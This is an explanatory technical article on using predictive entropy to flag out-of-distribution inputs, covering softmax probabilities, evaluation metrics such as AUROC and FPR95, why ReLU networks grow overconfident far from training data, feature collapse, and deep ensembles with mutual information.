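# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs with predictive entropy: single networks, ensembles and adversarial training

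## What is predictive entropy, and how is it used to flag unfamiliar inputs?

Predictive entropy measures how evenly a classifier spreads its probability over the possible classes. It is near zero when almost all of the probability is on one class, and highest when every class has the same probability. When the entropy for a new input is unusually high, the input may be of a kind that was missing from the training data, so engineers use high entropy as a signal to hand the input to a person or a fallback system. The method takes little extra computation, because the classifier already computes the probabilities, and it needs no examples of unfamiliar inputs. However, it misses unfamiliar inputs when the classifier puts most of the probability on one class, which often happens.

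### From raw scores to probabilities

A probabilistic classifier takes an input, such as an image or a row of a table, and returns a probability for each of K classes. In a neural network the last layer produces K raw scores, the logits, which can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one. It exponentiates each logit and divides by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

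For example, logits of 4.585, 0 and 0 have exponentials of about 98, 1 and 1, so a lead of about 4.6 is enough to give the first class a probability of 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each.

Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, which for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label. A probability of 0.98 on the correct label gives a loss of 0.02, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, point out that this loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that no prediction has a lower average loss than the true class probabilities. For example, if 70% of inputs of some kind belong to class A, the average loss on them is lowest when the network assigns A a probability of 0.7. However, this average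 is taken over the training distribution, so the loss doesn't directly constrain the network's output on other kinds of input.

### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. In the usual image example, a classifier trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, is tested on NotMNIST, a dataset of letters in various typefaces at the same image size. The classifier has no output for "none of these", and its ten probabilities must sum to one, so when it is given a letter B, it still divides all the probability among the digits 0 to 9.

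The distinction between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is less clear-cut in tabular data. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) trained models on records from the intensive care units of a Boston hospital. Each row condenses the first 48 hours of a patient's stay into 588 numbers, such as minimum heart rate and mean blood pressure, and the model predicts whether the patient dies in hospital. The training patients are adults. A newborn's record fills the same 588 columns, so the model will return a probability of death for it, even though the newborn comes from outside the training population. A patient from another hospital with other protocols is also outside that population. The label still applies to these patients, since they too either die or survive, but the relation the model learned between the columns and the label may not hold.

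Researchers disagree about how different a distribution has to be before it counts as out-of-distribution (OOD). Ulmer and colleagues accept any difference in the distribution of the features. A single OOD patient can then look exactly like a training patient, in which case no score computed from that patient's row could tell them apart. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of detection methods, uses a stricter definition, which requires a region that contains arbitrarily close to all of the new distribution and practically none of the old. It also counts a blurred photograph of a dog as in-distribution for a dog classifier, because the photograph's label is still one of the known ones.

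### The entropy formula

For class probabilities p₁ to p_K, the predictive entropy is

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

with the convention that a class of probability zero contributes nothing. The natural logarithm makes the unit the nat. Take the three-class prediction (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). The first class contributes 0.020 and the other two 0.046 each, for a total of 0.112 nats. The prediction (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) has entropy ln 3, or 1.099 nats, about ten times as much.

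No three-class prediction has a higher entropy than that. In general the maximum is ln K, which follows in one line from the concavity of the logarithm:

$$H(p) = \sum_k p_k \ln \frac{1}{p_k} \;\le\; \ln \sum_k p_k \cdot \frac{1}{p_k} = \ln K$$

Entropy reaches its maximum, ln K, only when all K classes are equally probable. This maximum is 0.693 nats for two classes, 2.303 for ten and 6.908 for a thousand, so a threshold set for one classifier can't be reused for another with a different number of classes. In practice, much of the relevant variation is close to zero. *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors* (2026) plots entropies over the full range from 0 to ln K, and again in a close-up that stops at 0.12 by default.

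Entropy is highest when predictions are uniform. Ulmer and colleagues, and Ulmer and Cinà (2020) in their follow-up *Know Your Limits*, give the correct formula but mistakenly say that entropy is high when predictions agree on one class. Other papers, such as *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors*, deliberately flip the sign so that more familiar inputs get higher scores.

### Turning the number into an alarm

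After training, the engineer computes the entropy of each input in a held-out set of in-distribution data and picks a threshold that most of the values, commonly 95%, fall below. The system then flags any new input whose entropy exceeds the threshold. The data must be held out because the network has already fitted its training examples, so their entropies are usually lower than those of new inputs of the same kind. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) uses this procedure for tabular foundation models, which are large pretrained networks for tables. It sets the threshold at 5% false alarms and includes entropy as one of its baselines, but it scores whole batches of rows instead of single rows.

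A threshold chosen this way fixes the false-alarm rate on familiar data but doesn't guarantee how many unfamiliar inputs will be caught. Tuning it on examples of OOD data might improve detection, but Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) argue in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* that nobody can assume to know what the unseen inputs will look like. Benchmarks often pick a separate threshold for each OOD dataset, whereas a deployed system must use a single threshold. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend setting it on in-distribution data, or on a validation set of OOD inputs kept out of the final test.

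### Measuring how well it works

Suppose a digit classifier receives twenty digits and five letters. Sixteen of the digits have entropies below 0.10, and the other four have entropies of 0.20, 0.35, 0.50 and 0.90. The letters have entropies of 0.10, 0.30, 0.95, 1.10 and 1.40.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution input, with ties counted as half. Five letters and 20 digits make 100 pairs. The letter at 0.10 scores higher than 16 digits, the letter at 0.30 scores higher than 17, and each of the other three scores higher than all 20. The letter therefore scores higher in 93 of the 100 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.93. Guessing would give 0.5. The name comes from an equivalent calculation, which plots the share of letters flagged against the share of digits flagged at every possible threshold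 and takes the area under the curve.

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted at a single threshold, the one that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. Here 95% means nineteen digits, so the threshold lies just above 0.50. The letters at 0.10 and 0.30 are also accepted, so the FPR95 is 2 out of 5, or 40%, despite a high AUROC of 0.93.

FPR95 has two meanings in the literature. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that some papers treat in-distribution inputs as the "positive" class, as in the definition above, while others treat OOD inputs as positive. Zhang and colleagues use the second convention, so their FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. With five letters, that means catching all five, which also flags four of the twenty digits. The same scores therefore give an FPR95 of 20% instead of 40%.

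Both measures are easier to understand with histograms of the digits' entropies and the letters' entropies plotted on the same axis. If the histograms do not overlap, AUROC is 1 and FPR95 is 0%. If they coincide, AUROC is 0.5 and FPR95 is 95%, because any threshold that accepts 95% of the digits accepts the same share of letters. In between, AUROC depends on the overlap as a whole, while FPR95 depends on the share of letters with entropies below the digits' 95th percentile. FPR95 therefore rises sharply if many letters have entropies near zero, or if a long tail of ambiguous digits pushes the threshold up. Neither measure reflects the width of a gap between the histograms. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues show with simulated scores that two detectors can both have a perfect AUROC although one has a wide range of safe thresholds and the other has hardly any.

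AUROC also doesn't reflect how rare OOD inputs are. The detector in the example catches 60% of OOD inputs and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. If 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD, it flags 60 of the 100 OOD inputs and 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones, so only about one in nine of its alarms is correct.

### The 2016 baseline, and how confidence relates to entropy

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) is the standard starting point for this kind of detection. It uses a simpler score than entropy, the confidence, which is the largest of the class probabilities, and treats a low value as a warning. It also proposes the test tasks and the use of AUROC.

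Hendrycks and Gimpel found that the raw probabilities were badly misleading but still useful for ranking inputs. A network trained on MNIST gave letters from NotMNIST a mean confidence of 92% and pure Gaussian noise 91%. They attribute this to the exponential in the softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities, so that uniform outputs are rare even for nonsense. But real digits got higher confidence still, and ranking inputs by confidence gave an AUROC of 85% for the letters and 90% for the noise. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the AUROC was 95% against photographs of scenes. The weakest result came from a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text and tested on weblogs. Its AUROC was 61%, not far above guessing, and its mean confidence on the weblogs was 93%.

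In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) measured an FPR95 of 34.7% for the baseline on a CIFAR-10 network given images from another photo dataset, so about a third of those images passed as familiar. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, Zhang and colleagues reported an AUROC of 76% for the baseline on the harder OOD sets and 85% on the easier ones. Researchers still use it, though, and *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation on plant diseases, compares every other method with it.

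With two classes, confidence (the largest predicted probability) and entropy rank inputs identically, because entropy falls steadily as the larger probability rises from 0.5 to 1. With three or more classes, the rankings can differ, because entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. For example, the prediction (0.5, 0.5, 0) has lower confidence than (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), which suggests a less familiar input, but it also has lower entropy (0.693 versus 0.950 nats), which suggests a more familiar one.

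Such disagreements seem to matter little on ordinary image benchmarks. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) reports both scores for six sets of CIFAR-10 models on two OOD datasets. Entropy scored higher in all twelve comparisons, by between 0.15 and 0.54 percentage points of AUROC. Hendrycks and Gimpel had earlier found that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the prediction and the uniform distribution gave results highly correlated with those of confidence. That divergence equals ln K minus the entropy when measured from the prediction to the uniform distribution. So findings about one score are usually a fair guide to the other, at least with ten classes.

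### Two kinds of uncertainty

A prediction can be spread out for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data, so more data of the same kind would not remove it. A pen stroke halfway between a 4 and a 9 stays ambiguous however many digits the network was trained on, and two patients with identical charts may still have different outcomes. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge about the right model, and more data could reduce it. For example, if a network was trained without any newborns' charts, adding a few thousand to the training set would reduce its epistemic uncertainty about newborns.

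OOD detection requires a measure of epistemic uncertainty. The entropy of a single network's output does not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, so a sloppy 4 and a letter B can both score 1.1 nats. Averaging several networks makes it possible to split the total into the two parts. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make it their central criticism of uncertainty-based detectors that they conflate being uncertain with being OOD. Lust and Condurache (2020), in *A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks*, also warn that low uncertainty does not necessarily make an input less likely to lie outside the region where the network generalizes.

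### Calibration is a different goal

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match long-run frequencies, so about 80% of the digits it labels with 80% confidence should have that label. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues test calibration and behaviour on OOD inputs separately. This makes sense because engineers normally measure calibration on held-out data of the familiar kind. A digit classifier could be perfectly calibrated on held-out digits and still assign a probability of 0.98 to some digit when shown any letter of the alphabet.

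A badly calibrated network can also be a decent detector, because detection depends only on the order of the scores. For example, the MNIST network had 91% confidence in its answers on noise, all of which were wrong, but its AUROC was still 90%.

Temperature scaling, a common way to improve calibration, shows that calibration and OOD detection are only loosely connected. It divides all logits by one constant, chosen on held-out familiar data. With two classes, this cannot change the order of the entropies, so AUROC stays the same however much calibration improves. With more classes, the order can change somewhat. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues found that temperature scaling raised the confidence baseline's AUROC from 76.0% to 77.1% on the harder OOD sets and from 85.2% to 87.6% on the easier ones.

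## Why can a single network be as certain about unfamiliar inputs as about familiar ones?

Training fits a network's probabilities to the training examples but doesn't constrain its output elsewhere. In the most common kind of network, the logits change linearly far from the data, so the gaps between them grow with distance and the entropy falls towards zero. Unfamiliar inputs much closer to the data can also get low entropy, because the network may map them to the same internal features as familiar inputs. A single network's entropy still separates many unfamiliar images from familiar ones far better than guessing, but researchers disagree about why it works and how far to trust it.

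### What training leaves open

Two networks that give the same probabilities on the training examples have the same cross-entropy loss, however much they differ everywhere else.

In a toy problem from *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020), each input has two features, both drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The label is the sign of the first feature, with an occasional random flip, so the best possible classifier ignores the second feature. It makes the same prediction, with the same certainty, for (1, 1000) as for (1, 0), even though a value of 1000 is a thousand standard deviations from the mean and the input is clearly out-of-distribution. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the second feature measures, which can't be determined from the training data. If it is a medical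 measurement, a doctor would want to know about the extreme value, but the classifier would be right to ignore the surface temperature of a distant planet.

Training also tends to raise confidence in general. Suppose a two-class network classifies every training example correctly, with a logit gap of 5 in favour of the correct class. The loss per example is 0.0067. Doubling the weights and offsets of the last layer doubles the gap to 10 and cuts the loss to 0.00005, without changing any decision. As *Do Not Imitate, Reinforce* (2026) explains, no finite weights minimize the loss when the network can separate the data perfectly, so gradient descent keeps pushing the logits up. Engineers stop training at some point, and many add weight decay, a penalty on large weights. But the larger weights apply to every input, including those unlike anything in the training set.

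A common illustration is the two moons dataset, which has two interlocking crescents of points in a plane, one for each class. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) maps the entropy of a standard network over this plane. The network is uncertain only along the decision boundary, where its prediction switches from one class to the other. Elsewhere, the entropy is as low in the empty parts of the plane as on the crescents.

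### ReLU networks are piecewise affine

Each layer of the network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds offsets, and applies an activation function to each result. This function is usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

For any given input, some of the units are on (positive) and the rest are off (zero). As long as this pattern stays the same, every ReLU either passes its value through or outputs zero, so the whole network reduces to a single matrix and a single set of offsets:

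$$f(x) = Vx + a$$

Here f(x) is the list of K logits, V has one row for each class, and a has one offset for each class. A function of this form is affine. V and a change when the pattern changes, so the network as a whole is piecewise affine.

For example, a network might have one input x, two hidden units max(0, x) and max(0, x − 1), and a logit equal to twice the first unit minus three times the second. The logit is 0 for negative x, 2x between 0 and 1, and 3 − x above 1. Even if all the training data lie between 0 and 2, the logit continues along the straight line 3 − x to x = 1,000 and beyond.

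With more than one input, the pieces are regions of the input space with flat boundaries. The number of regions is finite because the number of on/off patterns is finite. Each region is convex, so the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The same description covers networks with convolutional layers, residual connections, and average or max pooling (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018, *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*).

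### What happens far from the data

For almost any input x, multiplying all of its features by a growing factor α moves the scaled input αx away from the origin along a ray. The ray may cross several regions, but it can't return to one it has left, because each region is convex and so contains every point between any two of its points. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves.

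Let vₖ be the row of V for class k in this last region. The gap between the logits of classes k and l is

$$f_k(\alpha x) - f_l(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k - v_l)\cdot x + (a_k - a_l)$$

The first term grows in proportion to α, and the second stays fixed. If k is the class with the largest value of vₖ · x, its lead over every other class grows without limit. The softmax probability of class k is

$$p_k = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k} e^{-(f_k - f_l)}}$$

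Every term in the sum shrinks to zero, so the probability tends to 1 and the entropy tends to 0 (Hein et al., Theorem 3.1).

The theorem requires that no region has two identical rows in V, since two classes with identical rows would keep a fixed gap between their logits. Hein and colleagues call this a very weak condition and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network breaking it, unless its output is constant. The output can be constant in a region where every unit of some layer is off. The theorem holds for "almost any" input, rather than every input, because two classes can tie for the largest value of vₖ · x. Such ties have probability zero for a randomly chosen direction. The theorem also requires that the input can grow without limit.

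The table below works through a two-class case with equal offsets, in which the original input has a logit gap of 0.5.

| Scaling factor | Logit gap | Confidence | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.0005 |

The original input's entropy is almost 0.693 nats, the maximum for two classes. The same input multiplied by ten would pass as familiar under most thresholds, although it is probably further from the training data.

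Hein and colleagues tested this on real networks. They generated images of uniform random noise and looked for the smallest factor by which they could multiply each image to raise the network's confidence to 99.9%. Such a factor existed for every image. Over 10,000 trials, the median was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 (a similar photo dataset with a hundred classes) and 28.1 for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

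Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, used a fixed factor of 10,000 and measured detection directly. Across five image datasets, standard networks had an FPR95 between 99.4% and 100%, so they accepted nearly all of the far-away inputs as familiar. The result was almost the same when they started from noise images and moved 10,000 units in a random direction, as the argument predicts, because any straight ray ends up in a single region wherever it starts.

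### Moving a single feature

Scaling every feature of an input at once is unusual, especially in tabular data. A patient's record is more likely to have one extreme value, such as a very high heart rate, while the other columns look normal. Ulmer and Cinà therefore study what happens when only one feature grows.

A ray parallel to one axis also ends in a single region, so the first step is the same as before. The gap between two classes now depends only on their entries in the column of V for the growing feature. Ulmer and Cinà show that if V has no zero entries in that last region, the class probabilities settle at fixed values. If the column also has no duplicate entries, one class ends up with all of the probability. With duplicates, the scores of two classes with the same entry change at the same rate, so the classes could keep sharing the probability in a fixed ratio.

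For a single network, the entropy therefore approaches a constant, which is zero when the column has no duplicates. Even a constant above zero is a problem, because making the value more extreme no longer makes the input easier to detect. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) restates the result and notes that the other common measures converge too, so replacing confidence with one of them does not avoid the problem. Ulmer and Cinà's proof also covers ensembles, which the next section discusses.

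Decision boundaries are an exception. In Ulmer and Cinà's plots of the two moons data, a band of uncertainty follows the boundary outwards, however far it goes. An input moving parallel to an axis normally leaves this band eventually. If the boundary runs parallel to that axis, the input can move along it without changing the prediction, but then V contains zeros and the condition fails. In one of their examples, about 6.3% of the plotted points broke the condition, all in one corner of the plane.

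The proof doesn't cover features with a limited set of values, such as blood type, because those values can't grow indefinitely. Ulmer and Cinà also leave open whether the proof extends to the GELU, a popular smooth approximation of the ReLU.

### Why temperature scaling doesn't help, and what could

Temperature scaling with a constant of 10 divides the gaps in the table above by 10, so the input has to be ten times further away to reach the same confidence. But the gap still grows in proportion to distance, so the entropy still falls to zero. Hein and colleagues conclude that no processing of the softmax output can reliably identify these inputs. They add that Liang and colleagues' method, which combines temperature scaling with a small change to the input, first moves the input towards higher confidence.

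A different kind of network does behave as one would want. In a radial basis function (RBF) network, each logit is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training examples:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_{ki}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_i \rVert^2}$$

The weight cₖᵢ sets the contribution of example i to class k, and γ controls how quickly the bumps fade. Far from all the examples, every bump is close to zero, so all the logits are too, and the softmax gives every class nearly the same probability. Theorem 3.2 of Hein and colleagues specifies how far is far enough. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training example, and let C be the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. Every class probability is then within ε of 1/K whenever

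$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma} \ln\!\left( \frac{C}{\ln(1 + K\varepsilon)} \right)$$

For example, with ten classes, γ = 1 and C = 100, all the probabilities lie between 0.09 and 0.11 once the input is at least 2.64 units from every training example, so the entropy is close to its maximum of 2.303 nats. However, RBF networks are hard to train. According to van Amersfoort and colleagues, researchers abandoned early versions for image recognition because the gradients vanished and the centres of the bumps were unstable.

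Layer normalisation can also limit an ordinary network's confidence far from the training data. It rescales the values inside the network to a fixed mean and spread for each input, so the values after it stay bounded however large the input becomes. Rashid and colleagues observe that such networks can't reach arbitrarily high confidence, and *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) argues that a single such layer is enough for stable behaviour far from the data. Batch normalisation, which uses averages from the training set, gives no such guarantee. Even with layer normalisation, a network can still be very confident about unfamiliar inputs. If the bound allows a logit gap of 10, a two-class network can be 99.995% confident.

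Rashid and colleagues propose adding an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. Its logit depends on the squares of the network's features, so it outgrows the ordinary logits, which are linear in those features. This reduced the FPR95 on far-away inputs to 0% on all five datasets. When the extra class had an ordinary linear logit instead, the FPR95 varied from 0% to 100%. Both versions need unfamiliar images for training.

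The theorem describes how ReLU networks behave when inputs can grow without limit. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) stresses that it is about ReLU networks and says people often overstate how general the theory is.

### Images have limits

Pixel values usually lie between 0 and 1, so an image scaled by 10,000 is no longer valid. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images for this reason. But when they scaled noise and reset any out-of-range values to the nearest valid value, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images still had a confidence above 95%. These images are strange, however, because about 88% of the pixel values end up at the maximum at the median scaling factor for CIFAR-10.

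Many failures involve ordinary, unscaled images. With confidence as the score, Hein and colleagues' standard MNIST network had an AUROC of 0.996 against greyscale photographs and 0.972 against Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing. Against EMNIST's handwritten letters, the images most similar to the digits, the AUROC was only 0.883 and the FPR95 was 37%. A network trained on CIFAR-10 had an FPR95 of 72% on CIFAR-100, with a mean confidence of 76%. Growth along a ray can't be the main explanation when the new images have the same range of pixel values as the old ones and look much like them.

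### Feature collapse

A classifier consists of a feature extractor, which turns the input into a list of numbers called features, and a last layer, which turns the features into logits. If an unfamiliar input and a familiar one have the same features, which van Amersfoort and colleagues call feature collapse, they also have the same logits, probabilities and entropy. Neither entropy nor any other score based only on those features can then separate the two inputs.

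Training for accuracy naturally leads to collapse. A dog classifier has to give similar outputs for photographs with different backgrounds, lighting and poses, so it helps to discard those differences. In the toy problem with the input (1, 1000), the best classifier discards the second feature. If an unfamiliar input differs from a familiar one only in what the network discards, the last layer receives the same features for both.

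In a related effect called neural collapse, training examples of the same class end up with nearly identical features. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses measurements of neural collapse to assess how prone a network is to feature collapse. Neural collapse can occur without feature collapse, and it is harmless if the features of unfamiliar inputs fall outside the tight clusters formed by the known classes.

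To prevent feature collapse, researchers try to preserve distances between inputs. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, state the requirement as

$$K_L\, d(x_1, x_2) \;\le\; d\big(z(x_1), z(x_2)\big) \;\le\; K_U\, d(x_1, x_2)$$

where z(x) is the list of features, d is a distance (measured in input space or feature space as appropriate), and K_L and K_U are positive constants. The upper limit stops small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features. The lower limit prevents collapse, because two different inputs can't have the same features.

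van Amersfoort and colleagues tested a training penalty meant to keep the network sensitive to its input. Their classifier, DUQ, replaces the softmax with an RBF output, which measures how far an input's features are from the centre of each class. When they trained it on CIFAR-10 and tested it against SVHN, the penalty raised the AUROC from 0.861 to 0.927, while accuracy fell from 94.2% to 93.2%. Without the penalty, DUQ did worse than an ordinary softmax network, which scored 0.906. So measuring distance is of little use if the features have already collapsed. On an easier pair, Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, the penalty made hardly any difference.

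This is good evidence that sensitivity matters, but the explanation is incomplete. The penalty acts on only one direction at each point, so in theory the features could still collapse in all the others. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their argument speculative.

### Why entropy often works anyway

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, 2021) point out that published AUROCs for single networks range from 75% to 99%, well above guessing, and that methods designed to capture uncertainty typically add only 1 to 5 points. They attribute this to two side effects of ordinary training.

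The arrangement of the classes in feature space affects how well entropy detects unfamiliar inputs. The loss is lowest when the classes form tight clusters, as far apart as possible, with their weight vectors pointing in evenly spread directions. This leaves a lot of space between the clusters, near the decision boundaries, where entropy is high. Pearce and colleagues trained small networks on three of the MNIST digits, with Fashion-MNIST as the unfamiliar data, and fixed the weights of the last layer in various arrangements. All the networks reached about 99.5% accuracy, but the AUROC was high only when the weight vectors' directions were evenly spread or the network was free to learn them.

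The other side effect is filtering. The network learns to respond to patterns that distinguish the training classes, such as the loops and strokes of digits. An unfamiliar image contains fewer of these patterns, or contains them in odd combinations, so its features tend to be smaller in total and less aligned with any class. To see the effect on entropy, write the logit of class k (without an offset) as

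$$z_k = \lVert w_k \rVert \, \lVert z \rVert \cos\theta_k$$

where wₖ is the class's weight vector, z is the feature vector and θₖ is the angle between them. Halving the length of z has the same effect as dividing the logits by a temperature of 2. Suppose there are three evenly spread classes with weight vectors of length 1, and the features point exactly towards one of them. A feature vector of length 4 gives a confidence of 0.995 and an entropy of 0.03 nats. A vector of length 1 gives a confidence of 0.69 and an entropy of 0.83 nats.

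Pearce and colleagues checked the filtering effect by training a network on MNIST digits reduced to 9 × 9 black-and-white pixels, then giving it about 100 million random patterns. The patterns it classified most confidently were noisy, but they all contained features resembling the digits.

They argue that pictures such as the two moons plot are therefore misleading. With two inputs, there is little to filter, and the most obvious way to create an outlier is to magnify a training point, which also magnifies its features. Such outliers are less relevant for images, text and audio, which have bounded ranges. They are more relevant for tables, where a column of measurements may have few natural limits. The section on hospital data discusses this further.

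Pearce and colleagues also estimated how much each cause of failure contributes. They trained networks on each of five image datasets and used the other four as unfamiliar data. They compared entropy with a density score, which measures how rare an input's features are among the training data. If the density score does better, the features contain information that entropy misses, and Pearce and colleagues attribute the difference to extrapolation. They attribute whatever the density score still misses to feature overlap, their term for feature collapse.

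| Trained on | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, density | Points lost to extrapolation | Points lost to feature overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3% | 99.5% | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.7% | 98.5% | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 90.9% | 93.2% | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | 89.3% | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6% | 82.5% | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Mean | 88.4% | 92.6% | 4.2 | 7.4 |

(The paper prints 0.7 for the overlap on CIFAR-10, but its other figures imply 10.7.)

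On average, overlap harms detection more than extrapolation does, which Pearce and colleagues believe goes against common intuition. This holds for the three sets of colour photographs, but extrapolation does more harm on the two simple greyscale datasets. The estimates are rough. If the density score fits the training features badly, its errors count as overlap, and the extrapolation column includes cases where entropy is high because familiar images are ambiguous. Entropy worked much better with networks pretrained on ImageNet, with a mean AUROC of 99.5% on a different group of datasets.

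This account explains why softmax confidence partly succeeds on one type of test, where the unfamiliar data come from an unrelated dataset and few of the familiar images are ambiguous. Pearce and colleagues warn that it may work less well on other types. Mukhoti and colleagues are more sceptical, and note that the density score beat entropy in Pearce and colleagues' experiments.

Mukhoti and colleagues mainly object that the entropy of an unfamiliar input can depend on which network computes it. They trained five softmax networks on the same one-dimensional data, with no examples between −2 and 2. All five had high entropy where the classes overlapped in the training data. Between −2 and 2, the same input could have low entropy in one network and high entropy in another.

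## How does averaging several networks raise entropy on unfamiliar inputs?

A deep ensemble uses the differences between networks that Mukhoti and colleagues observed. When several networks trained on the same data favour different classes, their average probabilities are spread over those classes, so the entropy of the average is high even if every network is certain. When they all favour the same class, the ensemble is about as certain as its members, so averaging helps only on inputs where the networks disagree. Networks trained from different random starting weights disagree more than slightly altered copies of one network, but they still share a lot, and researchers have tried several ways to make them differ more.

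### The averaging rule

An ensemble has M networks. For a given input, network m returns the class probabilities p⁽ᵐ⁾, and the ensemble's prediction is their plain average:

$$\bar p_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_k^{(m)}$$

The ensemble's predictive entropy is the entropy of the networks' average prediction. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five networks as a default. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review of the field, also describes five as common and reports diminishing returns beyond that. Computation, memory and storage grow in proportion to the number of networks, so five networks need five times as much of each as one.

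The entropy of the average can't be lower than the average entropy of the members. Each class contributes −p ln p to the entropy, and this function is concave, because its second derivative, −1/p, is negative. By Jensen's inequality, a concave function of an average is at least the average of the function's values. Adding up the classes gives

$$H(\bar p) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\big(p^{(m)}\big)$$

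The difference between the two sides is the mutual information. It measures how much, on average, the uncertainty about the label would fall if one knew which member had made the prediction. Substituting the definition of the average into the left-hand side gives another way to write it:

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H\big(p^{(m)}\big) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sum_{k} p_k^{(m)} \ln \frac{p_k^{(m)}}{\bar p_k}$$

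The right-hand side is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the members' predictions to the ensemble's. It is zero only when all the members return the same probabilities. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models*, apply the same decomposition to an average over all plausible networks, each weighted by its probability given the training data. They call the average entropy of the networks aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information epistemic uncertainty. A deep ensemble estimates both from a few networks.

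The entropy of the averaged prediction is never lower than the mean of the members' entropies, but it can be lower than one member's. Suppose that, in a two-class problem, one network gives class A a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.99. Their entropies are 0.69 and 0.06 nats. The average probability is 0.745, which has an entropy of 0.57 nats. This is higher than the mean of the two entropies but lower than the first network's. Averaging also raises entropy on familiar inputs when the members disagree about them, so the engineer has to set a new threshold using the ensemble's own entropies. Detection improves only if averaging separates the entropies of familiar and unfamiliar inputs more clearly.

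### Five certain networks and five unsure ones

Suppose five networks classify an input into one of two classes. Three give class A a probability of 0.99, and the other two give it 0.01. The ensemble's average is (3 × 0.99 + 2 × 0.01) / 5 = 0.598. The table compares this ensemble with one in which all five networks give class A a probability of 0.598.

| | Networks disagree | Networks agree |
|---|---|---|
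| Members' probabilities for class A | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.598 five times |
| Ensemble's probability for class A | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| Predictive entropy (nats) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Average entropy of the members (nats) | 0.06 | 0.67 |
| Mutual information (nats) | 0.62 | 0 |

Under most thresholds, each network in the first ensemble would classify the input as familiar, but the ensemble's entropy is close to the two-class maximum of 0.693. In the second ensemble, averaging changes nothing. Predictive entropy can't distinguish the two cases, but mutual information can. A later section discusses which measure detects unfamiliar inputs better.

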